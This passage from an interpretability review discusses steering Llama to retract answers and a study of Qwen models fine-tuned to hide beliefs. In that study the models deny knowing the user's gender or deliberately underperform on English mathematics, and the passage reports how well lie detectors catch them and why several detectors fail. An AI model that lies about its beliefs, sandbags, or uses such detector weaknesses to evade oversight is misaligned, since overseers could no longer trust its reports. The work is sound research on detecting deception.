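| Steering | Wrong answers withdrawn | Share of withdrawn answers that were wrong | Replies that stop right after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 90% | 74% |
| Toward "incorrect" | 93% | 52% | 0.2% |
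| Toward "correct" | 0.7% | 100% | 99% |

The model also withdrew many correct answers when steered toward "incorrect". This is consistent with steering having changed what the model believes about its answer, since better access to the facts alone would not have led it to withdraw correct answers.

Another possible explanation, suggested by the last column, is that the vector works by making the model keep writing, since a model that stops after its answer can't retract it. Yang and Jia tested this by adding the word "is" after each answer, which forces the model to continue. Without steering, this raised the share of wrong answers retracted from 26% to 57%, so retraction depends on opportunity as well as belief. But even with "is" added, steering raised the share to 97% or lowered it to 32%, so keeping the model writing can't be the whole explanation.

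They also built a vector from the behaviour itself, by contrasting answers the model had retracted with ones it hadn't. It worked less well, raising retractions to 73%. About 57% of the retractions it produced added something like "'s friend" or "'s teammate" to the name, a form that was overrepresented among the retracted answers used to build the vector. A vector built from a choice can pick up the way the model expresses that choice, which is also the danger in Phase 3 of the abstention study.

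The vector from trivia questions doesn't seem to be tied to a particular phrase. After Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", the original vector still controlled which ending the model wrote. But the vector could still represent a general tendency to contradict what came before, or a sense that an answer is implausible, and either might cause retraction without a change in credence.

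A smaller experiment on mathematics shows why controls are important. Yang and Jia took 188 problems that Llama had got wrong and steered it toward "incorrect" around its first mistake. It then solved 38% of them. Steering toward "correct", which should have reinforced the mistake, still led to the right answer in 18%. Apparently, disturbing the activations was enough to correct some solutions, so the 20-point difference is a better estimate of the direction's own effect than the full 38%.

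In this case, behaviour favours the probe over several measures taken from the output. The entropy of the answer's tokens and the variation among sampled answers predicted retraction with AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.53. But these measures concern how a model chooses an answer, and a model may produce an answer with low entropy and then retract it. P(True) and stated confidence would be fairer comparisons because they concern whether the particular answer is right, but the comparison doesn't include them.

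### Models trained to hold a hidden belief

A researcher can try to give a model a belief and train it to deny that belief, rather than infer what it believes from its choices. A good probe should then track the belief even when the model's output contradicts it. It is hard to be sure that the belief exists, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it or may only learn to repeat the sentence. Cooney surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

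The 13 models in "Did you lie?" (June 2026) are based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters that reason in writing before they reply. One type assumes that the user is female and denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly at mathematics questions in English. To create each model, Cooney wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected responses from the original model under that prompt, and had another model edit them for consistency. He then trained the original model on the edited responses without the system prompt.

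Cooney verified the beliefs mainly by reading the models' written reasoning, and discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But the training examples included reasoning, so the models may have learned to write about a belief without having it. He therefore tested two of the families on tasks unlike those in training. For example, a model that believes the user is female should use the feminine "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. The gender models based on Qwen 3.5 showed the intended belief in 60% of such cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. Like the abstention and retraction studies, these tests look for the belief in choices the model makes without being asked about it.

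Cooney then compared four lie detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies not flagged, so random guessing would score about 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, hidden beliefs | AUROC, hidden beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
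| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using token probabilities of replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Another model that reads the reasoning | | 0.82 | |

The first probe's accuracy was close to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply 75% of the time. Cooney had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses, and this threshold was evidently wrong for the new models. The probe therefore failed partly because of the same kind of readout problem that affects token probabilities.

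Fine-tuning didn't cause every drop. When Cooney gave the original models the gender secret in a prompt, without training, the first probe and the token-probability classifier were already poor at detecting it. The "did you lie?" probe worked well in that test, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline. Cooney trained the probes and the classifier afresh for each model, so the drops can't be explained by their having been fitted to another model's activations.

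The detector that reads the reasoning has an unfair advantage, as Cooney acknowledges. Suppose 100 lies rest on a real hidden belief, but only 60 come with reasoning that reveals it. Verification keeps those 60 and discards the other 40. A detector that catches 57 of the 60 and none of the 40 appears to catch 95% of lies, when it really catches 57%. A probe that catches 65% of both kinds would look much worse on the verified lies even though it catches more lies overall. A probe would also be most useful on the discarded lies, since a reader of the reasoning can catch most of the others.

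The test is also circular in a more general way, because a researcher needs some method of detecting a belief to prove that a model holds it despite denying it. The test can therefore include only beliefs that some method can detect. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other evidence in an audit.

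### Built-in beliefs or the model's own confidence as the standard

The main advantage of a built-in belief is that the researcher knows in advance what the model is supposed to believe and can make its output contradict that belief. The model's own confidence then can't be the standard for judging a probe. If a model denies knowing that the user is female, a low probability on "True" for "the user is female" might be part of the denial, and a probe that matched that probability would be wrong.

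On ordinary statements, the model's own confidence has two advantages. Measuring it requires no special training that may change how the model represents its beliefs, and it is graded. Cooney's verification supports the claim that a model holds a belief, but it doesn't show whether the model's credence is 0.75 or 0.99. The 78% rate of gendered translations measures how often the belief affects a response, not how strongly the model holds it. A probe that returned 0.99 for every built-in belief and 0.01 for its negation could therefore pass the test perfectly and still be useless for measuring uncertainty. The detectors in the study also had an easier task than a credence probe, since they only had to classify replies as lies or honest answers.

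Built-in beliefs can show whether a probe follows a belief that the model's output contradicts, while the model's own confidence can show whether the probe's numbers rise and fall sensibly on statements about which the model has no apparent reason to mislead. The facts implanted by Slocum and colleagues have something in common with both standards. The models mostly defended and used these facts openly, but like the built-in beliefs, they were meant to be believed outright.

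Researchers could also try to give a model graded beliefs by training it on documents about invented towns. Each town would have ten sources, of which six, eight or all ten would name the same founder. To keep familiarity constant, researchers would add mentions of some founders in unrelated documents, so that each founder appeared equally often overall. The model might not weigh the sources as a person would, so researchers would know only the intended order of its credences, not their exact values. If the model's bets followed that order, researchers could check whether the probe's readings did too, and whether steering along the probe's direction changed the bets.
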